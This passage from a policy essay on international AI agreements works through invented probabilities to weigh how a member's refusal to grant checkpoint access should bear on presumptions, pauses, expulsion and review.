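Under the breach rule, the outcome depends on the wording of the agreement. If members promised only to "cooperate", this member can argue that query access was enough. If they promised to hand over checkpoints on request, this member is in breach once the deadline passes, and nobody has to decide what the model can do. But a finding of breach does not itself stop the training, which could continue during a dispute over the penalty.

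Under the presumption rule, the other members treat the model as over the threshold. Whether the evidence supports this depends on how often members with nothing to hide would also refuse access. Suppose that after the query tests the evaluators put the chance of a crossing at 20%. They think 80% of members with a model over the threshold would refuse to hand over a checkpoint, and so would 50% of members without one, because everyone fears theft. By the odds formula used earlier for refused inspections, a refusal raises the chance of a crossing only to 29%.

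The evaluators then offer to test the checkpoint at the member's own site, on machines with no outside connection, and to take away only the scores. Suppose that, among members who refused to hand over a copy, 75% of those over the threshold would also refuse this offer, but only 15% of those below it would. The member's answer is now much stronger evidence of which side of the threshold it is on.

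| What has happened | Chance that the model is over the threshold |
|---|---|
| Query tests only | 20% |
| The member refuses to hand over a checkpoint | 29% |
| It also refuses a test at its own site | 67% |
| It accepts the test at its own site | 11% |
| It accepts, and a test that would catch four in five crossings finds nothing | 2% |

The others' response should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that letting a model over the threshold continue would do ten times as much harm as wrongly pausing one below it. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is over the threshold is above one in eleven, or about 9%. That chance was already 20% before the member refused anything, so the case for a pause rests on the possible harm, and the refusal adds little to it. The pause should end after the successful test, when the chance has fallen to 2%.

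If wrongly expelling a member would do as much harm as keeping a violator, expulsion is justified only when the chance of a violation is above 50%. With these invented rates, the first refusal leaves the chance well below that, but the second raises it above 50%. Even then, a third of the members expelled on such evidence would have had a model below the threshold.

A presumption can determine what happens to the model while the question is open. The breach rule can deter members from withholding what they promised, without requiring anyone to guess what the model can do. The no-effect rule suits gaps that no member caused, as long as the agreement still allows precautions that apply to everyone's models.

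### Conditions for a fair presumption

Before training begins, the agreement should list the access that members owe. Members can then save the required checkpoints and prepare a secure place to test them, and rivals cannot invent new demands later. The MIRI draft partly does this by naming training code, data and checkpoints, but it also lets the technical body request "any additional documentation". Such open-ended requests may be useful, but refusing one should not create a presumption against the member.

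Before presuming anything, evaluators should also have offered a secure alternative that addresses the member's stated reason for refusing. In the example, refusing that offer was much stronger evidence than refusing to hand over a copy. If no secure method exists, the members can still pause the model as a precaution, but they should not treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

Someone then has to determine why the question is still open. The three causes in the auditing standard are a good starting point, but the member's refusal may be only one of several causes. A practical test is whether the missing access would probably have settled the question. If the evaluators' tests were too weak to interpret the checkpoint even with access, the refusal did not cause the uncertainty. If war or an accident prevented access, the presumption should cover only what the member could still have provided,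 as with the accounts Iran could have sent for its undamaged sites.

The member also needs time to reverse its refusal. Five days may be enough to answer a question but not to set up a secure test that several rival governments trust. Several months would be too long if the member could finish training in the meantime. Pausing the disputed run until the deadline solves much of this problem, because the member then gains nothing by delaying. But the pause makes a false alarm expensive, so the evaluators should have a deadline too.

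The consequences should go no further than the doubt justifies. Members might require stronger security or stop the model's training and release, but only for the capability in question. A missing cyberattack test does not justify presuming that the model can design a biological weapon. The presumption should also not count as the "credible evidence" that would permit an attack under the MIRI draft. A pause may cost the member money and time, but it can be lifted if the member turns out to be innocent, whereas the bombing of a data centre cannot be undone.

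The member should be able to ask for a quick review by people whom neither it nor its rivals control. The reviewers would check only whether the agreement listed the access, whether the alternative was secure, and whether the refusal caused the gap. They would not have to decide how capable the model is. An AI agreement that shifts the burden of persuasion to its members should not copy the IAEA's rule that keeps paragraph 19 findings out of arbitration.
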